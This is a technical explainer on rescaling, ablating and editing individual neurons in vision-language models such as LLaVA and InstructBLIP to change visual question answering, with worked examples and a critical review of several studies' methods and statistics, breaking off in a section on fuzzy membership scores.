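# Rescaling neuron activations to change visual question answering, and the side effects

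## Neurons in a vision-language model and what rescaling them does

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. In visual question answering (VQA), a user gives it a photograph and a written question, and it writes an answer. Such a model contains several hundred thousand small units called neurons, and each neuron outputs a number, its activation, for every word and every patch of the image. Some activations rise when a particular object is in the picture, others when the question is of a particular kind. Since 2023, researchers have multiplied chosen activations by a constant while the model runs and measured how its answers change. A factor above 1 amplifies a neuron, a factor between 0 and 1 suppresses it, and a factor of 0 ablates it, so that it contributes nothing.

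Rescaling a neuron's activation requires no retraining, and one line of arithmetic describes the immediate effect. The effect on the model's answers is harder to predict, because the same neuron is also active on questions the researcher did not have in mind.

### From image to answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), a model that can take a photograph of a man in a dark purple shirt and the question "What color is the shirt?" as input. It consists of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. A 2026 survey, *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models*, still describes this layout as standard.

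The image encoder is a network that cuts the picture into small squares and outputs one vector for each. LLaVA uses CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In the later version, LLaVA-1.5, the picture is 336 pixels on a side and the encoder produces a 24 × 24 grid of vectors (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). Each of these 576 vectors corresponds to a square of 14 × 14 pixels.

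The projector converts these vectors into a form the language model can use, since the model's usual input is one vector for each word or piece of a word. In the original LLaVA, the projector is a single matrix $W$. It multiplies the encoder's output $Z$ to give $H = WZ$, a sequence of vectors with as many dimensions as the word vectors. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The language model then receives 576 image tokens and a few dozen text tokens as one sequence, where a token is a single item in the sequence.

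For each token, the language model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention carries information between tokens, so the colour of an image patch can reach the last token of the question. The feed-forward block, which contains the neurons, works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model scores every word in its vocabulary by comparing the last token's residual stream with a stored vector for that word. It outputs the highest-scoring word as its answer. For example, if "black" scores 4.0 and "purple" scores 3.8, the model answers "black" even when the correct answer is "purple".

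Developers differ in which parts they train. The original LLaVA team first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image–caption pairs, and then trained the projector and language model together, leaving the encoder unchanged. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that developers of most current models train the encoder and language model together. It also reports that training only a projector of 50 million parameters was enough to connect an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters. The weights of that language model's neurons were all set before it received any images from the projector.

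### One neuron

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the feed-forward block as a sum over its neurons. Let $x$ be the residual stream of one token as it enters the block. Neuron $i$ has an input vector $k_i$ and an output vector $w_i$, and neither changes once training is over. Then

$$a_i = f(k_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w_i .$$

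The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ points along $k_i$, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result, $a_i$, is the neuron's activation, a single number that differs from token to token. So the neuron always moves the residual stream along the same line, and the activation determines how far.

Llama, Gemma and many other recent models use a gated version, which goes back to *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Here each neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector $g$ and a linear input vector $u$, and the activation is a product:

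$$a = \text{Swish}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Swish is close to zero for very negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large positive $z$, but the second factor, $u \cdot x$, can have either sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. If $g \cdot x = 3$, the gate part is about 2.86, so the activation is 2.0 when $u \cdot x = 0.7$ and −2.0 when $u \cdot x = -0.7$. Amplifying the neuron in the second case makes it subtract more of its output vector.

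This matters because some studies do not record the full product. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, record only the gate part and count a neuron as firing when that part is positive. They would record 2.86 in both of these cases, even though the two contributions are opposite. Rescaling has the same effect either way, because multiplying the gate part by a factor multiplies the whole product by the same factor. But what is recorded does affect which neurons are chosen, since a neuron whose gate part is positive on every question about shirts may add its output vector on half of them and subtract it on the rest.

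The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 352,256 in all (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025, *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*). Each neuron has an activation at every token, so the image tokens of one photograph produce about 203 million activations.

### The effect of a scale factor

Multiply a neuron's activation by a scale factor $s$. Its contribution to the residual stream was $a\,w$ and is now $s\,a\,w$, so the edit has added the difference:

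$$s\,a\,w - a\,w = (s-1)\,a\,w .$$

Doubling or halving a neuron's activation doubles or halves its contribution, and setting $s = 0$ removes it. Scaling has no effect if the activation is already zero. When a researcher scales several neurons in the same layer, the resulting changes add up.

Rescaling a neuron by the same factor on every input is equivalent to changing the model's weights. Since $s\,a\,w = a\,(s\,w)$, one could multiply the output vector $w$ by $s$ once, save the model, and get the same answers with no intervention at run time. (In the gated form, multiplying $u$ by $s$ also works, but multiplying $g$ does not, because Swish is not linear.) Doubling a hundred neurons on every question therefore produces a slightly different model, and it is reasonable to evaluate it as one would a fine-tuned model, including on other tasks.

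No single set of weights can reproduce a factor chosen separately for each question. If $s$ is 2 for questions about clothes and 1 for all others, a rule outside the neuron has to set $s$ based on the question, and the system under test is the model plus that rule. *NeuronEye* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which small learned scorers rate groups of units for each question and image, and only selected image tokens are updated. Any gain in accuracy is then partly due to the scorers. A fixed factor applied to only some tokens, such as the image tokens, is also not equivalent to a weight change.

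Rescaling also differs from steering, a common edit that adds a fixed vector $v$ to the residual stream whatever the input, turning $x$ into $x + c\,v$ for some constant $c$. A steering vector for "purple" pushes towards purple even on a photograph of a snowfield. A rescaled neuron pushes in proportion to its own activation, so it has no effect on the snowfield if it is inactive there. This is an advantage if the neuron is inactive wherever the edit is unwanted. However, rescaling allows a narrower range of edits, because it can only push along the output vectors of the selected neurons. It also cannot help with an image in which the relevant neuron stayed at zero, for instance because the encoder missed the object.

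### From output vectors to words

One way to connect a neuron with an answer is to compare its output vector $w$ with the stored vector $e$ of each word in the vocabulary. The neuron directly adds $a\,(e \cdot w)$ to a word's score. Geva and colleagues call $a$ the dynamic coefficient and $e \cdot w$ the static score, because $e \cdot w$ does not depend on the input. Computing the static score for every word is called projecting the neuron onto the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words suggest what the neuron promotes. In GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019, one neuron's top words include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another's include "which", "whose" and "whom".

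Most neurons have less tidy lists. When Geva and colleagues had graduate students look through the top 30 words of 120 GPT-2 neurons, the students could assign about 37% of the words to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. The lists therefore carry information, even though most of the words fitted no pattern the students could name. They were still useful for choosing which neurons to change. Raising the weight of ten neurons, chosen for the words they promote, cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half.

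The method is less informative at image tokens. *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens, which projects the whole residual stream onto the vocabulary at each layer. The scores tended to be spread over many more words at image tokens than at text tokens. For an aerial photograph of New York, the top candidates at one image token included "Baltimore" and "Hermann", which are related in meaning but hardly describe the picture. The static score also calls for caution because it leaves out attention. The answer comes from the last token, so a neuron active at an image token can affect the answer only after attention has carried its contribution there.

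### A toy example

We can simplify the purple shirt example by ignoring later layers and normalisation and treating each colour as one token. If a neuron has an activation of 2 at the last token, and its static score is 0.3 for "purple" and 0.1 for "black", it contributes 0.6 of the 3.8 that "purple" scores and 0.2 of the 4.0 that "black" scores. Doubling the activation adds the same amounts again, raising "purple" to 4.4 and "black" to 4.2, so the answer is now correct.

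In another example, the same neuron also has an activation of 2 on a photograph of a man in a black shirt. The scores are 3.8 for "purple" and 4.1 for "black", so the unedited model correctly answers "black". Doubling the activation raises the scores to 4.4 and 4.3, so the model wrongly answers "purple".

| Shirt | Before: purple / black | Answer | After: purple / black | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
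| purple | 3.8 / 4.0 | black (wrong) | 4.4 / 4.2 | purple (right) |
| black | 3.8 / 4.1 | black (right) | 4.4 / 4.3 | purple (wrong) |

Accuracy is 50% both before and after the edit, even though both answers changed. Zhao and colleagues therefore report a flip rate alongside accuracy. The flip rate is the share of answers that change after an edit, whether for better or worse, and here it is 100%.

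The size of the factor matters too. Scaling by $s$ moves "purple" up relative to "black" by $(s-1) \times 2 \times (0.3 - 0.1)$, which is $0.4\,(s-1)$. Correcting the answer for the purple shirt takes a shift of more than 0.2, so $s$ must exceed 1.5. The answer for the black shirt stays correct only if the shift is less than 0.3, so $s$ must stay below 1.75. A factor of 1.6 gets both right, and anyone who tunes $s$ on these two photographs will find a factor in this range. But if a third photograph shows a black shirt on which "black" leads by only 0.1, every factor above 1.25 makes that answer wrong, so no factor gets all three right.

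Doubling the neuron also makes the black-shirt answer wrong because the neuron has the same activation on purple and black shirts. If its activation were 2 on purple shirts and 0.5 on black ones, doubling it would shift the black-shirt scores by only 0.1, and the black shirt in the table would keep its correct answer. Choosing the factor separately for each question would not fix this. The question is the same for both photographs, so a rule that picks $s = 2$ for one and $s = 1$ for the other must use the image to tell the shirts apart, which the model failed to do.

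In a real model, the arithmetic holds at the neuron's own layer but is only a guide after that, because normalisation rescales the residual stream before each block and later neurons respond to the change. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 language models. Among neurons that write along a direction they respond to, those in early and middle layers mostly reinforce it, while in later layers more of them write against it. The effect of rescaling an early neuron could therefore grow or shrink before it reaches the scores. They inferred this from the weights and did not rescale any neurons, so the size of the effect on the scores has to be measured.

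### Neurons that respond to several things

For each neuron in LLaVA-1.5, Xu and colleagues looked at the 50 inputs, out of about 23,000, that activated it most. One neuron responded to lamps and little else. Another responded strongly to both donuts and carrots, and a third to people in some pictures and a bracket in others. Neurons like the last two, which respond to unrelated things, are called polysemantic. Doubling the donut-and-carrot neuron's activation to help with questions about donuts also doubles it on pictures of carrots, where it raises the scores of the same words.

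The boundaries between concepts are partly a matter of taste. Xu and colleagues note that "airplane" and "airport" could count as two concepts or as one, aviation. They also measured how well a one-sentence description predicts a neuron's activity. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and used them to predict the neuron's activity on each text token, while Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines the objects named in a prompt, made the predictions for images. The average correlation with the real activations was 0.16 for neurons that respond to images, 0.24 for those that respond to text and 0.235 for those that respond to both. Some of the shortfall must come from crude prediction, since the image predictor could only mark a region as fully on or fully off. But the correlations are low enough that a label such as "lamp neuron" summarises the neuron's strongest responses and leaves most of its behaviour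 undescribed, while a scale factor acts on all of that behaviour.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for cleaner units than neurons. Concepts may correspond to overlapping directions in a model's activations, each spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns to rebuild each activation vector $h$ as a weighted sum of directions, $h \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$, while keeping nearly all the weights $z_j$ at zero. A direction $d_j$ together with its weight is called a feature. Scaling a feature by $s$ adds $(s-1)\,z_j\,d_j$ to the activation vector, so the arithmetic is the same as for a neuron. Researchers hope to find a unit that is active on donuts and not on carrots, but the training doesn't guarantee this, and the rebuilt vector never quite matches the original. The "neurons" in *NeuronEye*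 are entries in a sparse code of this general kind, not units native to the model.

### VQA v2 and its scoring rule

Several of the experiments measure gains on VQA v2, a dataset of about 1.1 million questions on 204,721 photographs, according to the VQA project's website. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) presented the first version in *VQA*, but models could do well on it without using the picture. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. To address this in the second version, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, asked crowd workers to find, for each question, a similar image with a different answer.

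The photographs of the purple and black shirts are such a pair. An edit that makes "purple" more likely for every image tends to get one photograph right and the other wrong. The pairing only partly protects against such edits, because the workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the most common answer for the new image was the same as for the original.

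Ten people answered each question. For any nine of them, a model's answer scores $\min(n/3,\,1)$, where $n$ is the number of people among the nine who gave that answer. The final score is the average over all ten groups of nine. If two of the ten people gave the model's answer, eight groups include both and score 2/3, and two groups include only one and score 1/3, so the average is 0.6. The possible scores are 0, 30, 60, 90 and 100%, for answers given by zero, one, two, three, and four or more people. In *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018) give the example of a question about how some vegetables are cut, where "diced" scores 100%, "cubed" 60% and "with knife" 30%. They also show that an answer can score 100% while a different one is more popular, and that even a perfect model cannot reach 100% on the whole dataset, because some questions have no answer that at least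 four people gave.

According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the evaluation code matches answers by exact string after only lowercasing letters, dropping articles and most punctuation, and turning number words into digits. "Yellow" can earn full marks where "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" earns nothing, so the LLaVA-1.5 team appended an instruction to answer with a single word or phrase. Editing neurons can therefore change the score just by making answers longer or shorter, even if the model recognises the same things. With that instruction, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 78.5 on VQA v2 in 2023 and the 13-billion-parameter version scored 80.0. Both had trained on the dataset's training images.

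A rise from 78.5 to 79.5 is one percentage point, or about 1.3% in relative terms. If every answer earned either full marks or none, that would be a net gain of 2,140 correct answers on the validation set's 214,000 questions. The gain could come from 2,140 corrections and no new errors, or from 12,140 corrections and 10,000 new errors.

Papers do not always make clear whether they report changes in accuracy in percentage points or relative per cent, and the two differ more when the starting accuracy is lower. The abstract of *MMNeuron* reports "a 10% change of accuracy at most" from editing neurons, but no figure in the paper's accuracy table changes by more than 4.5 points. The 10% probably refers to questions about aerial and satellite images. On these, Huo and colleagues found that the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, fell from 42.5% to 38.5%, a loss of 4 points, or 9.4%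 of the starting accuracy.

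## Early experiments: editing captions and switching off neurons for image domains

The first researchers to edit neurons in this way worked with captions. To find where in the model an image turns into words, they looked for neurons that raise the score of a particular noun. A year later, Huo and colleagues studied question answering by switching off neurons that are active mostly on one kind of image, such as satellite photographs.

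### Gradient scores in a text-only transformer

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a model that joins GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to BEIT, an image encoder trained only on images. A single matrix connects the two, and training on captions changed only that matrix. So if a neuron in GPT-J responds to horses in photographs, its weights were set before GPT-J received any images.

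The team first checked whether the matrix itself turns image patches into words. They found the words nearest to each patch's vector and used an automatic measure called CLIPScore to rate how well they fitted the picture. These words scored 19.17, about the same as words nearest to random vectors (19.22), so the translation had to happen inside GPT-J.

To find the neurons responsible, the team scored each one for its effect on the first noun in the caption. Let $z$ be the neuron's value at an image patch, just before the nonlinearity, and let $y_c$ be the model's score for the noun $c$. The neuron's attribution score is

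$$g = z\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z} .$$

The derivative is the rate at which the noun's score rises as $z$ rises. Multiplying it by $z$ gives $g$, an estimate of how much the score would drop if $z$ went to zero. For example, if $z = 2$ and each increase of 0.1 in $z$ adds 0.03 to the score of "horse", the derivative is 0.3 and $g$ is 0.6. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with $z$, and Schwettmann and colleagues call it a rough heuristic, but one backward pass through the network computes it for all of GPT-J's roughly 459,000 neurons.

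They then projected the output vectors of the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image onto the vocabulary, which gave a list of top tokens for each neuron. About half of these neurons had readable lists, with English words for at least seven of the top ten tokens. The best-fitting lists had an average CLIPScore of 23.43, close to the 23.62 of the model's own captions, while lists paired with the wrong images scored 21.74. The project page for *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* shows a neuron that promotes "swimming", "fishes" and "water" and is most active on parts of images that contain water.

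Finally, the team ablated neurons in order of their score and tracked the noun's probability. Ablating the first 6,400 neurons, about 1.4% of the total, cut the probability by 80% on average. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers hardly changed it.

This is good evidence that the high-scoring neurons matter for producing the noun, but weaker evidence that they matter only for that noun, because the probability of "horse" would also fall if the edit damaged captioning in general. The paper's examples give some reason to worry about this. Schwettmann and colleagues list the 20 highest-scoring entries for each of seven sample images, and one neuron appears on five of the lists, although the images range from sports to a river. Its top tokens include "lihood" and "Advertisements". Ablating it presumably affects captions on many subjects.

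### Scoring neurons without gradients

Later in 2023, Pan, Cao and colleagues studied two models built for images, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*. InstructBLIP has an extra component, the Q-Former, which condenses the image into 32 vectors before the language model receives it.

Their score needs no gradient. When the model is about to output a noun $t$, each neuron has an activation $a$ at the last token and an output vector $w$, and the noun has a stored vector $e_t$. The contribution score is

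$$s = a\,(e_t \cdot w) ,$$

which is the neuron's direct addition to the noun's score, as in the purple-shirt example. It therefore misses any effect through later layers, and any neuron that is active only at image tokens.

So the two scores select different neurons. Schwettmann and colleagues found most of theirs in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28, while Pan and colleagues found most of theirs in the higher layers. For a photograph of a snowy church, the top neuron by the new score promotes "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche", while the top neuron by the gradient score promotes fragments such as "dex" and "igung". Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that their method is more precise. But an early neuron can affect the word "church" by activating later neurons, in which case its own output vector need not resemble the word.

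Some of their other tests have a similar problem. To measure sensitivity, they compared each noun with the top ten tokens of its neurons, using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. In LLaVA, their neurons scored 0.794, against 0.652 for the gradient method. To measure specificity, they compared the neurons' contributions to ten related words, which averaged 2.333, with those to ten random words, which averaged 0.014. But they had selected the neurons partly for how well $w$ matches the noun, and they defined the related words as the ones that each neuron promotes most. Both results would be high even if the neurons had little to do with the image.

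The tests across images are more informative. For a given noun, Pan and colleagues took five images containing the object and counted how many of the top 100 neurons all five shared. The overlap was above 20% in LLaVA and mostly above 40% in InstructBLIP, while the gradient method's was mostly below 10% in LLaVA and 30% in InstructBLIP. Shuffling the image patches also changed their method's selection less than the gradient method's. So the same neurons tend to come up for the same noun, which is necessary for choosing neurons on some images and editing them on others.

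### Replacing one noun with another

For each noun in a caption, Pan and colleagues then added random noise to the output vectors of its top five neurons. One image had the caption "a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky". With noise in the "sky" neurons, LLaVA wrote a fluent description of a tree and its leaves but didn't mention the sky. With noise in the "tree" neurons, it repeated phrases about a "Hamon's Garden", and with noise in the "branches" neurons, it produced a meaningless string of letters. Adding the same noise to five random neurons left the caption unchanged.

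That control is easy to pass because a randomly chosen neuron probably has a small activation, and noise in its output vector is multiplied by that activation before it reaches the residual stream. A better control would use five neurons that are just as active but unrelated to the noun. The random ablations in GPT-J have the same weakness.

Their most striking experiment replaced the noise with a calculated change. To make the model write $t_1$ ("monkey") where it would have written $t_0$ ("cat"), they replaced a neuron's output vector $w$ with $w' = w + \Delta w$ and used gradient descent to minimise

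$$a\,(w' \cdot e_0 - w' \cdot e_1) + \beta\,\lVert \Delta w \rVert ,$$

where $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the stored vectors of the two words. The first term falls as the neuron promotes "monkey" more and "cat" less. The second term is a penalty meant to keep the change small, so that other words are safe.

As written, the penalty does not do this very well. Suppose $a$ is positive and $\Delta w$ has length $r$ and points from "cat" towards "monkey". The first term then falls by $a\,r\,\lVert e_1 - e_0 \rVert$ and the penalty rises by $\beta r$. Both changes are proportional to $r$, so if the fall is larger than the rise, a longer $\Delta w$ is always better. In that case the learning rate and the number of steps determine the size of the edit.

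Unlike a scale factor, this edit can make a "cat" neuron promote "monkey" even if its output vector did not point that way before.

The edits worked on the example images. InstructBLIP's caption of a white cat sleeping in a tree became "a white monkey sleeping in a tree", and other targets produced a white clock or a white food sleeping in a tree. Only the noun changed, even when the resulting sentence made no sense. The edits changed LLaVA's captions less cleanly. In the November 2023 version of the paper, the edit towards "clock" gave "a clock clockwise, a clock on a tree, and a clock in a tree".

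Pan and colleagues also ran a small check on unrelated output. They edited LLaVA to turn "bird" into "cat" or "horse", using a photograph of a bird on a beach, and then tried the edited model on two other images. A rocky river with no bird in it got exactly the same caption as before. A pigeon in a puddle on a city street became "a cat sitting in a puddle of water" with one edit and a horse in a pond surrounded by leaves with the other. More than the noun changed in these captions, since the street disappeared from both and the pond and the leaves were new. The unchanged river caption is encouraging, but one example is too little to show that the edit is harmless on images without birds.

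Later researchers used these scores as baselines for their own methods of choosing neurons. Fang, Bi and colleagues proposed another attribution method in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2024). Wang, Zhao and colleagues went on to adjust activations to improve question answering in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

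### An entropy score for image domains

Huo and colleagues looked for neurons based on the model's input instead of its output. Earlier research had found neurons in multilingual language models that are active mainly on one language, and the group looked for neurons that are active mainly on one type of image. They used five question sets: VQA v2 for everyday scenes, RS-VQA for aerial and satellite images, PMC-VQA for medical images, DocVQA for documents and LingoQA for scenes from a car's camera. They studied LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, including neurons in the image encoder and in the projector or Q-Former as well as in the language model.

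For each neuron and each domain $i$, they calculated $p_i$, the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero. They divided these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and took the entropy:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{DAPE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} q_i \ln q_i .$$

Domain activation probability entropy (DAPE) is highest, at $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, for a neuron that is active equally often in all five domains, and zero for a neuron active in only one. Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of remote-sensing tokens and on 2.5% of tokens in each other domain. The normalised shares are 0.8 for remote sensing and 0.05 for each other domain, and the entropy is 0.78. Huo and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy in each part of the model.

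Dividing by the sum discards how often the neuron is active overall. A neuron with shares of 0.4% and 0.025% also has an entropy of 0.78, even though it is almost always inactive. A second rule therefore assigns a neuron to a domain only if $p_i$ for that domain exceeds a threshold. A neuron can pass the threshold in several domains. The domain counts for LLaVA-NeXT add up to 7,082, but 1% of its 454,700 neurons is about 4,550, which means that many of the "domain-specific" neurons must belong to two or more domains.

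Unlike the two earlier scores, DAPE does not take the model's output into account. A neuron can be active only on satellite images and still have no influence on the answer. The score also ignores the size of the activation, and in gated models it counts only the gate part. The five sets also differ in more than image domain. Driving questions come with several images each and are worded differently from medical questions, so a neuron that responds to the wording of driving questions would look like a driving neuron.

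### Accuracy after ablation

Huo and colleagues switched off each domain's neurons, first in each part of the model separately and then in all parts together, and tested the model on questions from that domain. Most changes were small. The table gives the largest ones in both directions, including some from an appendix on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT.

| Model | Questions | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
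|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | remote sensing | 42.5 | 38.5 | −4.0 | −9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | driving | 20.6 | 24.2 | +3.6 | +17.5% |
| InstructBLIP | driving | 20.6 | 18.0 | −2.6 | −12.6% |
| InstructBLIP | everyday scenes | 66.1 | 68.6 | +2.5 | +3.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | remote sensing | 54.2 | 48.3 | −5.9 | −10.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | driving | 37.2 | 33.5 | −3.7 | −9.9% |

The abstract's "10% change of accuracy at most" probably refers to the first row, but that limit is too low even as a relative change, since the driving score of the smaller LLaVA-NeXT rose by 17.5%. Huo and colleagues kept the sentence in the abstract of the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2024.

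The two gains are more interesting because they are the first reports that switching neurons off can raise VQA accuracy. Huo and colleagues left the driving gain for future work, and there are good reasons to doubt it. It appeared when they ablated the 13 driving neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's projector. But they also measured that this ablation moved the model's final hidden states by 0.0%, and an edit that does not move the final state cannot change the answer. LLaVA-NeXT's driving scores before and after the ablation are also identical to InstructBLIP's, which rose from 20.6 to 24.2 when they ablated the driving neurons in its language model. Two such different models are unlikely to share both figures by chance, so a copying error seems possible. In the 13-billion-parameter model, every ablation lowered the driving score.

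Randomness in the answers is another possible cause. The team set a temperature of 0.9, which has an effect only if the software picks each word at random according to its probability. If it did, some answers would differ between two runs of the unedited model.

InstructBLIP's gain on everyday scenes is harder to dismiss. It came from ablating 543 neurons across all three parts of the model, fewer than one in a thousand. But the accuracy table has no random-neuron control, so we can't tell whether these particular neurons were lowering accuracy or whether ablating many other sets of 543 would have had the same effect. Changes in the form of the answers could also have contributed, since VQA v2 scores answers by exact string match.

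The test sets may also have been small. For the 13-billion-parameter model, every accuracy on everyday, medical and remote-sensing questions corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 201. For example, 109 out of 201 is 54.2% and 97 out of 201 is 48.3%. If each set had 201 questions, the largest fall in the table is a net loss of 12 correct answers. The model could have lost 12 and gained none, or lost 30 and gained 18. If each changed answer were equally likely to get better or worse, a split at least as uneven as the first would occur about once in 2,000 trials, and one at least as uneven as the second about once in nine. A flip rate would have distinguished the two cases.

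Each domain's neurons were also tested only on that domain's own questions. The results therefore don't show whether ablating the remote-sensing neurons leaves answers to everyday questions unchanged, as the label "domain-specific" suggests.

### Large shifts in hidden states, small changes in accuracy

Huo and colleagues also measured how far the ablations moved the hidden states after the last layer. They divided the length of the change by the length of the original state, so 50% means that the change was half as long as the original state. The results below are for the smaller LLaVA-NeXT, with each domain's neurons ablated in all parts of the model.

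| Question set | Neurons ablated | Shift | Shift with random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 (everyday) | 756 | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| PMC-VQA (medical) | 1,161 | 31.0% | 18.9% |
| LingoQA (driving) | 1,717 | 35.7% | 16.0% |
| DocVQA (documents) | 843 | 46.8% | 21.8% |
| RS-VQA (remote sensing) | 2,605 | 49.9% | 32.8% |

A hidden state can move by half its length while accuracy falls by only four points, which seems odd. Huo and colleagues conclude that both models "fail to take full advantage of the domain-specific information". In their view, the hidden states contain this information, but the language model hardly uses it, so removing it lowers accuracy only slightly.

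A simpler explanation is that most directions in the hidden state don't affect which word the model outputs. Suppose the state has just two components, and the answer is "yes" if the second is positive and "no" if it is negative. Moving the state from (4, 1) to (2, 1) shifts it by 49% of its length but leaves the answer at "yes". A move from (4, 1) to (4, −0.1) changes the answer to "no", though that shift is smaller, at 27%. The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to its effect on accuracy.

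The size of the measured shift also depends on which tokens are averaged. The answer depends on the last token, and after the last layer the states of the image tokens no longer affect it. If the average includes image tokens, which far outnumber the text tokens, it could be large even when the last token's state hardly changed. The results by module are compatible with this. In LLaVA-NeXT, ablating the image encoder's neurons accounts for practically the whole shift, while ablating the language model's 2,120 remote-sensing neurons changed the states by 0.02%.

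In both models, ablating the domain neurons shifted the hidden states about 1.5 to 3 times as far as ablating the same number of random neurons. So the entropy score finds neurons with more than average influence on the hidden states. But ablating random neurons also moved the states by up to a third of their length, which shows that much of the movement has nothing to do with domains.

Accuracy could stay stable for two other reasons, even if the models use domain information fully. First, more than 99% of the neurons remain, and some of them may carry the same information. Second, a model that performs poorly in a domain has little accuracy to lose there. PMC-VQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. InstructBLIP scored 30.9% with its medical neurons ablated throughout the model and 32.6% with only those in the language model ablated, which is about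 6 and 8 points above guessing.

Ablating the remote-sensing neurons in the larger LLaVA-NeXT's language model reduced its correct answers by about a tenth, which also fits poorly with the underuse reading. Amplifying the neurons would test that reading more directly, but Huo and colleagues only set activations to zero. If these neurons carry useful information that the model underweights, a scale factor above 1 should raise accuracy, and raise it more than the same factor does when applied to random neurons.

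## Amplifying neurons for objects and question words

Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether amplifying selected neurons (making them more active) improves visual question answering, which Huo and colleagues had not tested. Accuracy rose by about 0.2 percentage points in LLaVA-NeXT and slightly less in Janus-Pro, a model that also generates images. When the team ablated the selected neurons in LLaVA-NeXT, its performance fell by around 10%. To interpret these numbers, we need to know how the team chose the neurons and how strongly it amplified each one.

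### Removing an object from an image

The two scores from 2023 rate a neuron by its effect on the next token, so they work for "dog" but not for "fire hydrant", which takes several tokens. Wang and colleagues instead compared the model's activations with and without the object in the image, for each of the 80 kinds of object labelled in MS COCO, a large photograph collection.

For each category, the team used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 200 images from captions that mention the object. While making an image, Stable Diffusion computes attention scores between each word of the caption and each region of the picture, and high scores for "dog" show roughly where the dog is. The team split the image patches into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster and treated the high-scoring cluster as the dog. They then replaced the vectors of those patches with random noise just before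 the first transformer layer of the vision-language model's image encoder.

The model then wrote a caption for each version. LLaVA-NeXT described one original image as "a dog swimming in the water" and the version with noise as "water with ripples". For each neuron, the team averaged the activation over all the tokens of each caption and took the difference:

$$\Delta = \bar{a}_{\text{original}} - \bar{a}_{\text{noise}} .$$

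A neuron that averages 3.1 during the first caption and 0.6 during the second has a difference of 2.5.

Wang and colleagues checked that the noise removes mainly the intended object. In tests on five categories, the noise substantially lowered the CLIPScore between the image and the object's name, while the scores for other things in the picture stayed the same or rose. Adding noise to the same number of random patches had a negligible effect.

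This is good evidence about the images but weaker evidence about the neurons. The two captions contain different words, so a neuron that is active whenever the model writes "dog" or "swimming" will also have a large difference, even if it has little to do with the picture. Having the model process the same caption for both versions would have separated the effect of the image from the effect of the words. The distinction may not matter much for question answering, since the answer is also a word, but it affects what the label "dog neuron" means.

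### A membership degree for each neuron

Wang and colleagues built one fuzzy set of neurons for each object. In a fuzzy set, an idea Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, each item belongs to some degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains an item or doesn't.

For each of the 200 images, they listed the 100 neurons with the largest differences. A neuron's response stability $c$ is the share of images for which it made the list. Its mean activation delta $s$ summarises how large the difference was on those images. The text calls this a geometric mean, but the formula takes the square root of the ordinary average:

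$$s = \sqrt{\text{average of } \Delta \text{ over the images where the neuron made the list}} .$$

The membership degree $\mu$ is the product $c \cdot s$, rescaled so that the lowest product for that object becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

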